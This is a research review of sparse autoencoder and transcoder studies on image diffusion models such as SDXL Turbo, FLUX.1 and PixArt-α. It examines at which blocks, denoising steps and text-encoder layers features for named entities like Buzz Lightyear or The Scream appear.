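This seems to conflict with the window experiment of Basu and colleagues, in which layers at about the depth of down.2.1 determined whether SDXL drew Snoopy or an ordinary dog. The design of RIEBench probably explains much of the difference. The two pictures in a pair share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so they tend to have similar layouts, and features that are equally strong in both get a score of zero. By up.0.0, 34 transformer layers have already processed the pig. Its features at that block can be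 copied regardless of which earlier block made it a pig, so the counts show where a difference is easy to copy but may be weak evidence of where it arose.

Changes of pose fit this explanation less well. A jumping dog has a different layout from one lying down, but up.0.0 still supplied the most features. That category has only 20 pairs, though, and a few features at down.2.1 could matter more than many at up.0.0.

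### Names in the appendices

Surkov and colleagues list example prompts for 48 effectively random features, 12 per block, and for some they picked by hand. None of these features is tied to a single entity.

When one of a feature's examples contains a famous name, the others usually suggest that the feature responds to something broader. A feature at up.0.1 has one example about Angela Merkel speaking to the media and another about the patriarch of Ukraine speaking to reporters, so it may respond to something common at press conferences. The examples for one feature at mid.0 include the Statue of Liberty, a sweatshirt and an old painting of a man in uniform.

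The best candidate for an entity feature is the hand-picked feature 89 at down.2.1. All three of its examples name StarCraft 2 or Overwatch, two video games from the same company. These subjects are narrower than "video game" but broader than one character, and the feature may represent the look of game artwork. As with the captions for down.2.1, the sample is too small to rule out entity features, since the four dictionaries hold 20,480 features in total.

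The hand-picked features at up.0.1 include several for the coats of particular animals. Feature 4977 fires on a white tiger in the snow and on a mural of a tiger. The researchers call it a "tiger texture" feature and painted it onto the faces of a pirate and a cat. It is specific to one species but represents only the animal's surface, so a feature in a late block can be very specific without helping to determine what the picture contains.

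### Ships, elephants and breeds of dog

Generated images don't come with labels, so it is difficult to measure how specific their features are. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) used labeled photographs instead. They added a little noise to each photograph, fed it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and recorded the activations at the bottleneck and in the up path. They trained a small classifier on the activations from each location. The table gives the percentage of photographs each classifier labeled correctly.

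| Source of the activations | Breeds of cat and dog | Aircraft models | Caltech-101 (kinds of object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 70.0 | 51.8 | 87.6 |
| First up block | 73.3 | 50.5 | 86.5 |
| Second up block | 88.6 | 65.1 | 87.7 |
| Third up block | 81.6 | 50.3 | 81.1 |

The second up block is clearly the best place to find a breed or an aircraft model. For Caltech-101, which has classes as different as ships and elephants, the bottleneck is just as good. The third up block is worse than the second on all three datasets.

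Kim and colleagues also trained SAEs at each of these places. On the pet photographs, features at the bottleneck grouped animals lying on a blanket or dogs seen from the side, whatever their breed. The second up block had features for Persian cats and Newfoundland dogs, and the third had features for grass and for black-and-white coats. They conclude that content goes from coarse to fine and back to coarse as depth increases, which would mean that a later block can be less specific than an earlier one, even within the up path.

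The order was different on Caltech-101: features at the bottleneck picked out sailing ships and elephants, while features in the second up block grouped sketches and objects on a white background. Kim and colleagues suggest that rough shape is enough to tell these classes apart. A ship and an elephant have different outlines, which fit easily on the bottleneck's 8 by 8 grid, but a Samoyed and a Keeshond have much the same outline and differ mainly in their coats. The depth at which a category becomes visible seems to depend on what distinguishes it from other categories. This fits the contrast at down.2.1 between "The Scream" and politicians' faces.

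The SAEs provide weaker evidence than the classifiers. To measure how pure a feature is, Kim and colleagues took the ten images that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. For breeds, the average was 8.6 in the second up block and 9.5 at the bottleneck, where lower is purer. The dataset has 37 breeds, and if their labels run from 1 to 37, ten random images would score about 10. By this measure, the average feature is only slightly purer than chance, even in the best block. The measure is also poor because it treats breeds 1 and 2 as more alike than breeds 1 and 37. When GPT-4o judged the images, it rated 47% of the most active features in the second up block as fine-grained, compared with 25% at the bottleneck, but the researchers warn that its answers were noisy.

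Their results with a prompt are more relevant to Buzz Lightyear. In one version of the experiment, the prompt named the breed that CLIP had guessed from the photograph, as in "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet". Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 85.3% at the bottleneck but only from 88.6% to 90.7% in the second up block, which reduced the gap between them from 19 percentage points to 5. Part of the gain must come from CLIP's guess, which the classifier could pick up from the activations. But a user who wants a picture of a Samoyed also names the breed in the prompt, so the blocks near the middle of the network probably hold more about the breed during ordinary generation than the experiment with empty prompts suggests.

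Naming the aircraft helped much less and slightly lowered accuracy in the second up block. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because captions in the training data rarely mention specific aircraft models. A simpler explanation may be that many of the guessed names were wrong, since the two CLIP models in their comparison identified only 19% and 43% of the aircraft.

Breeds are the closest concepts to specific entities that anyone has measured across these blocks, but they are still general concepts, just narrow ones. A feature for Akitas should fire on every Akita, while a feature for Hachikō, the Akita whose statue stands in Tokyo, should fire only on him. Breeds also differ in fur and ears, whereas paintings and logos often differ in layout, so the best depth for breeds does not reliably indicate the best depth for paintings.

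Kim and colleagues also took no measurements in the down path, which includes down.2.1, because skip connections pass its contents to the up path. A classifier can find information in a block even if the network never uses that information to generate an image.

### From the first denoising step to the last

None of the experiments so far separates the order of the blocks from the order of the denoising steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4, both at the bottleneck and at the nearest cross-attention block on either side of it.

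To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and had vision models outline and name the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where it fired overlapped the object enough. They then used the labeled features to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, before the model has removed any noise, predictions at the bottleneck already overlapped the actual areas by about 26% (shared area divided by combined area). Accuracy had leveled off by the middle of the run.

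All three blocks gave usable predictions, and Tinaz and colleagues found no strong specialization in composition among them. This qualifies the idea of a "composition block" but doesn't refute it, because every block can contain layout information even if one block is the most effective place to change it.

They also edited pictures at the bottleneck during different stages of generation. In one test, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, sea and sand, and paintings.

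| Part of the run | Object in the chosen quarter (chance is 25%) | Picture closer to the intended style | Average change to the picture in the style test (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Layout is thus easiest to change in the early steps and style in the middle ones. Style edits made in the early steps rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. The style test counts any increase in CLIP similarity as a success, so the 69% and 78% success rates should be compared with the roughly 50% that random changes would achieve.

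The layout test has a different weakness. The researchers set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early steps, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so weaker edits may account for some of the drop. They probably don't account for all of it, since even the middle edits were strong enough to distort the pictures.

Different blocks seem to take effect at different denoising steps. When Surkov and colleagues restricted their edits to short stretches of a 25-step run of SDXL, features at up.0.1, the style block, started to work later in the run than features at down.2.1, the composition block. The composition block therefore acts while the layout can still change, and the style block acts after that.

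Tinaz and colleagues also provide some evidence that features apply to fewer things as image generation proceeds. The average similarity among the names attached to each feature rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.66 at the last, while the average similarity between different features fell from 0.43 to 0.34. In one picture, the area predicted for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last, perhaps because narrower features now covered them.

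The trend is modest, and part of it may come from the labeling. At the first step, features match the final objects only loosely, so they are more likely to be given unrelated names. The names are also generic object tags, which would hide most specific entities. One feature is labeled "white house, building", which could mean the president's residence or any house painted white.

Yeung and colleagues looked more closely at when features enter the picture. From each activation a after the first, they subtracted the part that their linear prediction could explain:

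rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

They trained one SAE jointly on the first of the six recorded activations and the five remainders r. The linear prediction carries a feature forward once it has appeared, so the SAE doesn't need to represent it again at each later point. As a result, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their weight on a single transition between points, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the unmodified activations.

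The three illustrated features seem to progress from general to specific content. An early one represents a woman as the main subject, a middle one represents the front of a house with its lawn or driveway, and a late one represents necklaces on display busts. However, the necklace feature was the only one of eight shortlisted late features whose top images had an object in common, so most of the others probably don't represent narrow kinds of object.

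In a second, more informative experiment, Yeung and colleagues took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench and switched from one prompt to the other partway through a 50-step run. They measured the change in the edited area with LPIPS. The 90th percentile was 0.63 for a switch at step 9, 0.40 at step 19, 0.15 at step 29 and 0.04 at step 39. A prompt that mentioned Buzz Lightyear only from step 39 on would almost certainly come too late to put him in the picture. Entities therefore need to enter early in the run, when the layout can still change, and the blocks that control layout are a natural place for this to happen.

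### Where Buzz Lightyear fits

These results support "general first, specific later" if the phrase refers to scale. The network determines content that affects the whole picture before local detail and surface texture, across denoising steps and, less strictly, across blocks. A feature for Buzz Lightyear at down.2.1 fits this order if it mainly supplies his outline and position. The exact shade of green on his suit could still come from up.0.1.

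Neither the specificity scores for SDXL Turbo nor the results of Kim and colleagues on Caltech-101 support a different rule, that features for broad categories such as "toy" come in earlier blocks than features for particular toys. The feature would be a counterexample to this rule. Tinaz and colleagues found a mild trend of this kind, but across denoising steps rather than blocks.

Goodfire's finding is therefore less unusual than it first appears, but it is still unclear whether entity features are more common at down.2.1 than elsewhere, because all of Goodfire's examples come from that block. Surkov and colleagues have released SAEs for all four blocks, and running them on a few hundred prompts that name characters, logos and paintings would show in which block such features are most common. If a Buzz Lightyear feature at up.0.1 produced only white plastic with green trim, that would be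 good evidence that the network represents his shape in one block and his surface in another.

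## Franchises, names and objects in diffusion transformers

The blocks of a U-Net differ in grid size as well as depth, and either could affect which features they contain. In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX.1, all blocks work on the same grid, which has 32 by 32 patches for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The first 19 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, called "double" blocks, have separate streams for the prompt and the image. An entity could therefore have one feature in the text stream, where its name is, and another in the image stream, where the picture forms.

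Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, looked for features in the text and image streams of FLUX.1 [schnell], which they run with four denoising steps. They found a text feature for a franchise and another for people's names in general. None of the 21 image features they describe, from three sample blocks, represents a named entity. The significance of that absence depends on how they found the features and which ones they looked at.

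### Transcoders

Each block has attention layers, which pass information between positions, and a fully connected network (an MLP), which processes each position on its own. The MLP takes in a vector x and produces a vector y, which the block scales and adds to the stream. An SAE trained on y learns to rebuild y from y itself. Mazur and colleagues used transcoders instead, which learn to predict y from x:

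z = ReLU(Ex + c)

y′ = Dz + b

These equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but each feature describes a step in a computation. Row i of E is the pattern that feature i detects in the MLP's input, and column i of D is what the feature adds to the output. Training reduces the squared distance between y and y′ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths z. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, 16 times the length of the vector. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, and more at block 18 for comparison. At blocks 6, 12 and 18, the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output about as well as, or slightly better than, SAEs with the same number of active features.

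The advantage of transcoders is that researchers can trace where a feature comes from. Several MLPs, each with thousands of neurons, lie between an SAE feature in block 5 and another in block 9, so the effect of the first on the second is hard to calculate. Mazur and colleagues replace each MLP with its transcoder and hold the attention weights at their values for the current picture. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then

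A = z(g · d)

where z is the earlier feature's strength, d is the vector it adds to the stream at a strength of 1, and g is how strongly the later feature responds to a change in each number of the stream. The contributions of all earlier features, the transcoders' errors and the original inputs add up, with a constant, to the later feature's value before ReLU.

Given the prompt "a white stop sign", the model studied by Mazur and colleagues often draws a red sign. They found that text features for stop signs contribute positively to an image feature for red, while text features for white contribute negatively. To use invented numbers, if these contributions were +4 and −3, the red feature would get +1 and fire, and the sign would come out red.

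The tracing is incomplete. Earlier features accounted for only 46% of the total for image features, and errors accounted for another 30%. Earlier features accounted for 84% for text features.

The method could show whether a feature for "The Scream" draws on general features for faces, railings and orange skies or mostly on the painting's title. The nearest example in the study is an image feature for watercolor at block 11. Its sources include image features for clouds and steam and for bright multicolored pictures, and text features for pastel colors and light haze, but none for the objects in the picture. So a feature with a single direction can still depend on several more general features. Mazur and colleagues present this case as an illustration and did not measure it.

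### Blocks 6, 12 and 18

Mazur and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, through FLUX.1 to find out what the features represent. For each feature, they kept the five prompts that activated it most strongly. The table gives examples from three of the 19 blocks with separate streams: one early, one middle and one late. Blocks are numbered from zero.

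| Block | Text stream | Image stream |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Crochet teddy bear"; "Mickey Mouse" and "Disney World"; taking a photograph | Vertical edges; diagonal lines; red areas; pure white areas |
| 12 | Personal names; phrases such as "four photos"; plural objects | Bicycles; necks of wine bottles; cats' eyes; mustaches and beards; reflections; shadows |
| 18 | The marker at the end of the prompt; the first word; food | The floor or tabletop; the right-hand edge of the main object; tiled bathrooms; city views |

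The feature for "Mickey Mouse" and "Disney World" is the closest to an entity. A cartoon mouse and a theme park look quite different, so they probably have the company in common, and the feature isn't dedicated to either. It resembles the feature in SDXL Turbo whose examples all name StarCraft 2 or Overwatch. Prompts that name other characters would clarify the Disney feature's range. If it fires on "Donald Duck" but not on "Bugs Bunny", it represents Disney. If it fires on both, it represents cartoon characters or something broader.

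Another text feature at block 6 fires on prompts with "Irish flags", "Mexico" and "Santa". Mazur and colleagues suggest that the common factor is a palette of green, red and white. But the Irish flag has orange where the Mexican flag has red, and a feature for national and seasonal festivities would fit the examples about as well, so these few examples don't settle what the feature represents.

At block 12, one text feature fires on "Matt Wieters", "Rachel Ray" and "Jeff Bridges", a baseball player, a television cook and an actor. It seems to represent that a word is someone's name. The earlier block has a feature for a single franchise, so the order is the reverse of "general first, specific later". This may not mean much, because the separate text encoder has already processed the names before block 0, and a feature for names in general doesn't rule out others for particular people. FLUX.1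 may use the general feature to prepare for a face while attention supplies the particular person's features. That would resemble Goodfire's observation about generic faces in SDXL Turbo, but nobody has tested it in FLUX.1.

Most of the text features examined at block 18 no longer respond to particular words. Mazur and colleagues think that the image stream has absorbed most of the prompt's content by then. The image stream might therefore contain more information about names at this block, but the examples there are surfaces, outlines and types of scene.

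Block 18 is only a third of the way through the model by number of blocks, and about halfway by parameter count. Mazur and colleagues trained no transcoders for the 38 "single" blocks that follow, because 38 more would have taken too much computing time. A feature for Buzz Lightyear's face or a building's exact façade could appear in those blocks.

A transcoder also shows only what one MLP adds. Shabalin and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which is the sum of everything the blocks so far have added. At layer 18 they found features for hats and faces, so FLUX.1 still represents objects at this depth, even if the MLP there mostly adds information about layout and setting. The studies also differ in that Shabalin and colleagues used one-step generation and smaller images.

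Layout features appear in later blocks than features for edges and object parts, whereas in SDXL Turbo an early block controls composition. A late block can still help set the layout early in the run, because every denoising step uses every block. The feature for floors and tabletops at block 18, for example, is strongest at the first step. At block 6, features for color peak in the first two steps and features for edges and lines in the last two.

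*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from PixArt-α, an older diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. The SAE features represent general concepts, including near and far objects, shadows, kinds of thing such as eagles and Rococo buildings, and parts such as an eagle's beak.

### A bat without baseball

An entity's identity may depend on features that nobody would label with its name. Mazur and colleagues tested something like this with an ordinary object, a baseball bat. They traced the sources of a text feature for "baseball bat" and chose two groups of five text features:

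- The concept features fire on the words "baseball bat".
- The context features respond to related words, such as "batter" and "glove". They contribute to the bat without firing on the words "baseball bat" in the prompt.

They then multiplied the strength of every feature in one group by −15, which reverses the features' effect instead of only removing it. They tested this on 16 prompts with three starting noises each, making 48 pictures per group. Three people judged the pictures without knowing which features had changed.

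| Suppressed features | Shape kept, identity lost | Object replaced or gone |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Without the concept features, the bat often turned into something related, such as a ball. Without the context features, it usually became a plain wooden stick. When the researchers suppressed both groups, only one of the 48 pictures still showed a recognizable bat.

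The size of the effect depends on how the pictures are labeled. A vision-language model classified the identity as lost in only 37.5% of cases for the context features, because it counted many of the plain sticks as bats. The context features still had the larger effect. It is hard to say when a stick stops being a baseball bat, and a lost identity would be easier to judge for an entity with a fixed appearance.

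If entities work in the same way, suppressing features that fire on "Buzz Lightyear" could replace him with another toy. Suppressing features for space travel and animated films could instead leave a generic astronaut. These broader features would fail the specificity test because they also fire on many other prompts, but Buzz's identity would still depend on them. A search for one dedicated feature would miss this kind of representation.

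When the prompt used "bat" to mean the animal, the traced sources included features for wings, Batman and darkness. A Batman feature that contributes to an image of an ordinary bat is not strictly dedicated to Batman, even if his name dominates its strongest examples. It may respond to the word "bat" inside his name, or to dark winged figures in general.

Color can be part of an object's identity too. In another experiment, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features for typically red things. Across eight prompts, with 30 starting noises each, the share of pictures with the requested color rose from 36% to 82%. White stop signs and blue pomegranates mostly came out as requested. But none of the 30 pictures for "a blue strawberry on a white plate" contained a strawberry, apparently because FLUX.1 couldn't draw a recognizable one without its links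 to red.

A similar test could be useful for logos. If the Bitcoin logo behaves like the stop sign, suppressing orange should leave a white disc with the right letter on it. If it behaves like the strawberry, the logo should become unrecognizable, which would suggest that its features depend on both color and shape.

### Where names enter the picture

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, took a different approach and asked which blocks pass a name's information to the image. Their test set includes 31 copyrighted characters, 20 landmarks, 30 celebrities, 40 animals and the styles of 1,108 artists. For each block, they calculated how much each word of the prompt adds to an image patch through attention:

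contribution = ‖Σ aₕvₕWₕ‖

Here aₕ is the attention weight from the patch to the word in attention head h, vₕ is the word's value vector, and Wₕ is the matrix that converts the head's output back to the size of the stream. The sum runs over all heads. Zarei and colleagues averaged the result over patches, prompts and starting noises, then ranked the blocks by this average.

They then checked the ranking by changing the prompt in only the top K blocks, much as Basu and colleagues had done for SDXL. For example, these blocks might receive "a character walking through a desert" while the others received "the Batman walking through a desert".

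Changing just two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably weakened the match between pictures and the characters' names. Landmarks, characters and celebrities disappeared more readily than animals as K increased. This suggests that named entities enter FLUX through fewer blocks than general concepts such as "panther" do. Zarei and colleagues give no separate figure for landmarks, and they show the positions of the blocks only as heatmaps, so their depth is hard to compare with that of down.2.1 in SDXL Turbo.

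The small number for FLUX may also have a technical cause. In PixArt-α, every block receives the same encoded prompt, so replacing it at one block doesn't change what the others receive. In FLUX, each block updates the text stream and passes it to the next. Replacing the text at one block could therefore also remove Batman's name from later blocks, unless the procedure restores the original text, which Zarei and colleagues don't describe doing. In that case, replacing the text at two blocks would affect many more.

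The numbers for artistic style are clearer in PixArt-α. Changing four of its 28 blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists, but removing Picasso's typically required changing six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of the artists in each group, and according to its output, simple, abstract styles needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is weak evidence because the output was based on the artists' names, not on measurements of the pictures. If the pattern holds, Munch's brushwork may be spread over many blocks even if the composition of "The Scream" is not.

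Attention was a good but imperfect guide to the most important blocks. Zarei and colleagues tried every window of six neighboring blocks in PixArt-α, and the best window lowered the style score from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks chosen using attention lowered it to 0.778, and finding them took about 1/28 of the computation.

All these results concern how information gets from the prompt to the picture. They don't show that the selected blocks store what Batman looks like, because the text encoder or later blocks could hold that information. A second experiment by Zarei and colleagues bears more directly on storage. They taught PixArt-α new subjects, such as one particular dog, from a few photographs, training only the nine blocks most important for the subject's general class. Compared with training the whole model, this made the pictures follow prompts better and did less damage to the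 model's ability to draw similar subjects, such as huskies and golden retrievers.

This suggests that a model can learn a new entity in the same blocks that handle its category and does not need a separate place for individuals. However, the comparison has no control with nine other blocks, which might have worked just as well.

When Mazur and colleagues suppressed text features for cats in FLUX.1 during the first two of four steps, the cat disappeared from 72% of 36 pictures. Suppressing them in the last two steps removed the cat from none. A feature for an entity's name could therefore pass or fail a removal test depending on the steps at which it is suppressed. The text features have to change before the image stream determines what the picture shows.

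### The limits of steering in FLUX

A feature can also fail a steering test because nothing in the picture is related to it, as with the anime-style feature Shabalin and colleagues tried. They think features in later layers have little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something suitable. If so, a Mickey Mouse feature at layer 18 might turn a cartoon mouse into Mickey but leave a bowl of fruit unchanged. Goodfire's pictures from an empty prompt suggest that steering at down.2.1 is less restricted, perhaps because more of the network comes after it.

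Shabalin and colleagues usually steered during the first five of seven steps, because steering at all seven produced visible flaws. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts. The method may be too weak to remove anything large, so a failure to remove an entity in FLUX is hard to interpret.

They also tried a dictionary whose entries are real activations, each copied from one patch of one picture. The method selects activations that the existing entries reconstruct poorly. On inspection, most entries represented colors, textures and regions, while the SAE had more features for objects such as hats and faces. A direction taken from a picture of Mickey Mouse could therefore respond to any flat black area.

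The automatic interpretability scores didn't capture this difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each feature from the images that activated it most strongly, then judged whether other images matched the description. The two dictionaries scored about the same because a feature for red can be as easy to describe as one for hats. A dictionary could therefore score high without any entity features.

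### How searches miss rare features

Mazur and colleagues selected 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder for display, about 0.5%. They also inspected roughly 2,000 features for their experiments, out of some 1.6 million in the 32 main transcoders. To decide which ones to look at, they ranked features by

score = Z√q

Z is the feature's peak response minus its average response, in standard deviations. The share q is the fraction of prompts on which the feature is among the 128 most active. They calculated the score separately for each denoising step and kept the highest value. They regard features that respond to only a few prompts as likely artifacts, and included the factor √q to lower the scores of such features. A dedicated feature for a rarely mentioned painting would also respond to only a few prompts, so √q would lower its score too.

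Suppose one feature ranks among the 128 most active on 20 of the 100,000 prompts and another ranks among them on 2,000. The values of √q are about 0.014 and 0.14, so the rarer feature's peak must be ten times as high, in standard deviations, to give the same score.

Rare features tend to have higher peaks on this scale because they are inactive on most prompts, which keeps the standard deviation small. If both features were at full strength on their own prompts and inactive on all others, Z would be about 71 for the rare one and 7 for the common one, which would cancel out the disadvantage. But if both also fire at a tenth of full strength on half of the remaining prompts, Z drops to about 18 for the rare feature and 6.6 for the common one, and the rare feature's score is less than a third of the other's. A feature for Mickey Mouse that responds faintly to other cartoon characters could easily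 lose its place this way.

Also, if only three of the 100,000 prompts mention a landmark, at least two of the five examples for its feature must show something else, so a researcher would probably label the feature too broadly.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded rare features with a fixed threshold. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and built a search tool for 30 of the SAEs. The tool generates 10,000 images from web captions and collects the patches on which each feature activates most strongly, taking at most one patch per image. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a shared space, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. When a user enters a description, the tool returns the feature whose average is closest to the description's vector.

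A feature enters the index only if it fires in at least 64 of the 10,000 images. In one dictionary, 16,232 features fired in at least one image, and the threshold excluded 478 of them. That is only 3%, but features dedicated to rare entities would be among them. An entity that appears in one image per thousand would appear in about ten of the 10,000, so a feature that fires only on that entity would be excluded. Any indexed feature that fires on it must fire mostly on other things.

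The search returns a best match even when the right feature is missing. A query for "The Scream" might return a feature for anguished faces, and steering with it could still bring the picture closer to the query, which is how Xu and colleagues measure success. Their 100 test concepts are attributes such as colors, materials and patterns, so the results don't show how well the tool would handle names.

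Good reconstruction does not guarantee that rare features are present either. One of their SAEs on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance using only 1.5% of its features. For each of the 30 searchable dictionaries, the index contained between 2% and 99% of the features, depending largely on the training method.

None of these studies covers an image generator released in 2026. Their methods could transfer to newer models, but entity features may appear at different depths in them, since Zarei and colleagues found large differences even between FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA.

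Searching from the entity rather than from the dictionary avoids most of the bias against rare features. Mazur and colleagues found some features by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. For a character, the pair could be "Buzz Lightyear on a shelf" and "a toy astronaut on a shelf". Huang and colleagues started from 1,000 images of each target. Xu and colleagues can subtract a general description from a specific one, so that "red dress" minus "dress" leaves mostly the color. This version of their search gave larger average gains in all 45 comparisons. Their index could include rare entities if they added about a hundred pictures of each to its 10,000.

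## How named things take shape in the text encoder

The text encoder finishes before the image generator's first block runs, so its output may already specify which character "Buzz Lightyear" refers to. A Buzz Lightyear feature at down.2.1 could then be mostly a copy of the identity that cross-attention layers read from that output.

Text encoders also learn from their own data. CLIP learned from pictures as well as captions, so its vectors for a name can reflect what the thing looks like. T5, the main encoder in FLUX and the encoder in DeepFloyd, is a language model that learned from text alone. Its vectors can encode that Buzz Lightyear is a toy astronaut from a film, and perhaps that his suit is white and green, but the image generator has to supply the rest of his appearance.

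### Pictures from unfinished encodings

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used the image generator itself to show what an encoder has represented at each depth. They stop the encoder after layer l and generate a picture from the vectors it has at that point:

pictureₗ = Diff(N(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the list of vectors after layer l, one for each token. N is the encoder's final normalization, which rescales these vectors, and Diff is the whole image generator. In ordinary use, l is the last layer. The method needs no extra training, so no added classifier can contribute information of its own. Pictures made without the normalization are meaningless.

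The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. Each encoder has about 24 layers. They took every fourth layer and generated four pictures per prompt from different starting noise. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered about 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether a particular animal was present. The table gives the main results for DeepFloyd.

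| What the prompt names | Layers at which the picture shows it |
|---|---|
| One everyday object | 4 to 16 |
| An object in a given color | 16 to 20 |
| Two objects, each in its own color | 20 to 24 |
| A familiar animal, such as a kangaroo | From as early as 8 |
| An unfamiliar animal, such as a dik-dik | Mostly the top layers |
| A celebrity's face | Only the final layers |

The early layers seem to represent the words of a prompt separately, with little information about how they relate. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gives a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gives a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer gives a cake on a cloud.

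This could matter for titles made of ordinary words. For "The Scream", an early layer might produce an image of somebody screaming, and a later one might produce the painting. "Buzz Lightyear" has no everyday meaning apart from the character. But the only entities Toker and colleagues tested were celebrities, not paintings, logos, landmarks or fictional characters.

### Kangaroos, dik-diks and Steve Jobs

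Toker and colleagues classed 20 animals as familiar, because their Wikipedia pages had at least 1,500 views a day, and 27 as unfamiliar, because theirs had fewer than 800. The division is a bit odd in places, with the narwhal among the familiar animals and the ladybug among the unfamiliar ones. As a check, they compared how often the names occur in LAION2B-en, a large collection of web images with English captions, and found the familiar names significantly more frequent.

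For the unfamiliar animals, they also asked whether the picture showed any animal at all, and whether the animal was in the right broad category, such as mammal or bird. With DeepFloyd's T5, as the layers progressed, the pictures showed first some animal, then one in the right category, and then the right species. CLIP's overall counts followed a similar pattern, but in individual cases the first meaningful picture was usually already close to the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it.

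The pictures of the 30 celebrities also developed from broad features to fine ones. The questions were whether the picture showed a person, whether the person's gender matched the celebrity's, whether the hair and clothing were in the celebrity's style, and whether the face was recognizable. In the pictures for "A photo of Steve Jobs", the general human form appears well before his face.

These results cover only prompts for which the finished encoding gave correct pictures, so an inability to draw some animals doesn't explain why unfamiliar ones take shape in late layers. When a prompt for a celebrity or an unfamiliar animal failed, an earlier layer had rarely succeeded, so the encoder seldom loses a name once it has retrieved it. But it often spoils combinations. When prompts for colored objects or for one object in or on another failed, an earlier layer had succeeded in about 80% of cases.

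Toker and colleagues conclude that encoders retrieve knowledge gradually, over many layers. This is reasonable, but the image generator learned to use only finished encodings. A picture of the right animal from layer 8 is therefore good evidence that the layer represents the animal, while a picture of the wrong animal is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the layer could hold the information in a form the generator can't use.

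This affects the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar animals. The generator was trained on many images of kangaroos and may be able to draw one from a rough vector, while it may need a nearly exact vector to draw a dik-dik. The difference could then arise in the generator even if T5 identified both animals at the same layer. The LAION check doesn't settle this, because image generators learn from data like LAION, while T5 learned from text. Training a classifier to name the animal from each layer's vectors would test the encoder more directly.

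Faces raise the same problem. A slightly wrong vector for a kangaroo probably still gives a kangaroo, but a slightly wrong vector for Steve Jobs gives a different man in a black turtleneck. Goodfire observed that SDXL Turbo uses generic faces at down.2.1. Faces probably come late in both the encoder and the generator because they depend on small differences. The encoder finishes before down.2.1 runs, so a late layer in the encoder can't by itself delay anything in the generator.

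### One token for the Golden Gate Bridge

Most names consist of several tokens, and any of them could encode what the name refers to. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded each prompt as usual, then replaced every token's vector except one with the vector for padding, the filler that brings short prompts up to a fixed length. If the picture still showed what the full name refers to, they called the remaining token representative. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. For "pelican", which T5 splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", only "lic" produces the bird.

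They did this for 3,891 words and phrases from two standard sets of prompts, mostly using FLUX.1 [schnell]. In 89% of cases, at least one token was representative, and usually only one or two were. When no token was representative, the thing was usually missing from the ordinary picture too. Removing all the unrepresentative tokens left 98% of correct pictures correct and reduced the share of failures from 16.5% to 13%. The phrases include landmarks such as the Sydney Opera House, but they give no separate figures for named entities.

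"Gate" can represent the whole bridge because each token in T5 receives information from the words before and after it. In CLIP, each token receives information only from earlier ones, and most of the meaning is in a single summary token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the other tokens were weak in SDXL Turbo, which uses CLIP. Information about the painting may therefore reach down.2.1 mainly through the summary token. If so, a map of the image's attention to the word "Scream" would miss much of the transfer.

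Neighboring words can also change what a token represents. For "bats fly around a baseball stadium", FLUX draws baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts with such mistakes and encoded the ambiguous phrase again without the rest of the sentence. When they put the new vectors into the original prompt, the share of wrong meanings in FLUX.1 [schnell] fell from 94% to 14%. So the wrong meaning was already in the encoder's output before the first block of FLUX ran. Mazur and colleagues traced features for Batman and darkness in FLUX's text stream for a prompt about the animal bat. Those features also start from vectors in which words have already influenced one another.

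### Changing the president in the encoder

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for where a name has its effect in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. They added noise to the name's word vectors, which ruined the picture, and then restored the output of one layer at a time from a run without noise. Only restoring the first self-attention layer's output at the last token of the name brought the picture back.

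This finding may be compatible with gradual retrieval, though the two seem to conflict. Restoring the first layer gives all the later layers a clean version of the name, so the first layer could be the best place to restore a name even if the later layers do most of the identifying. The finding also fits the observation that CLIP's first meaningful picture of an animal is close to its last one.

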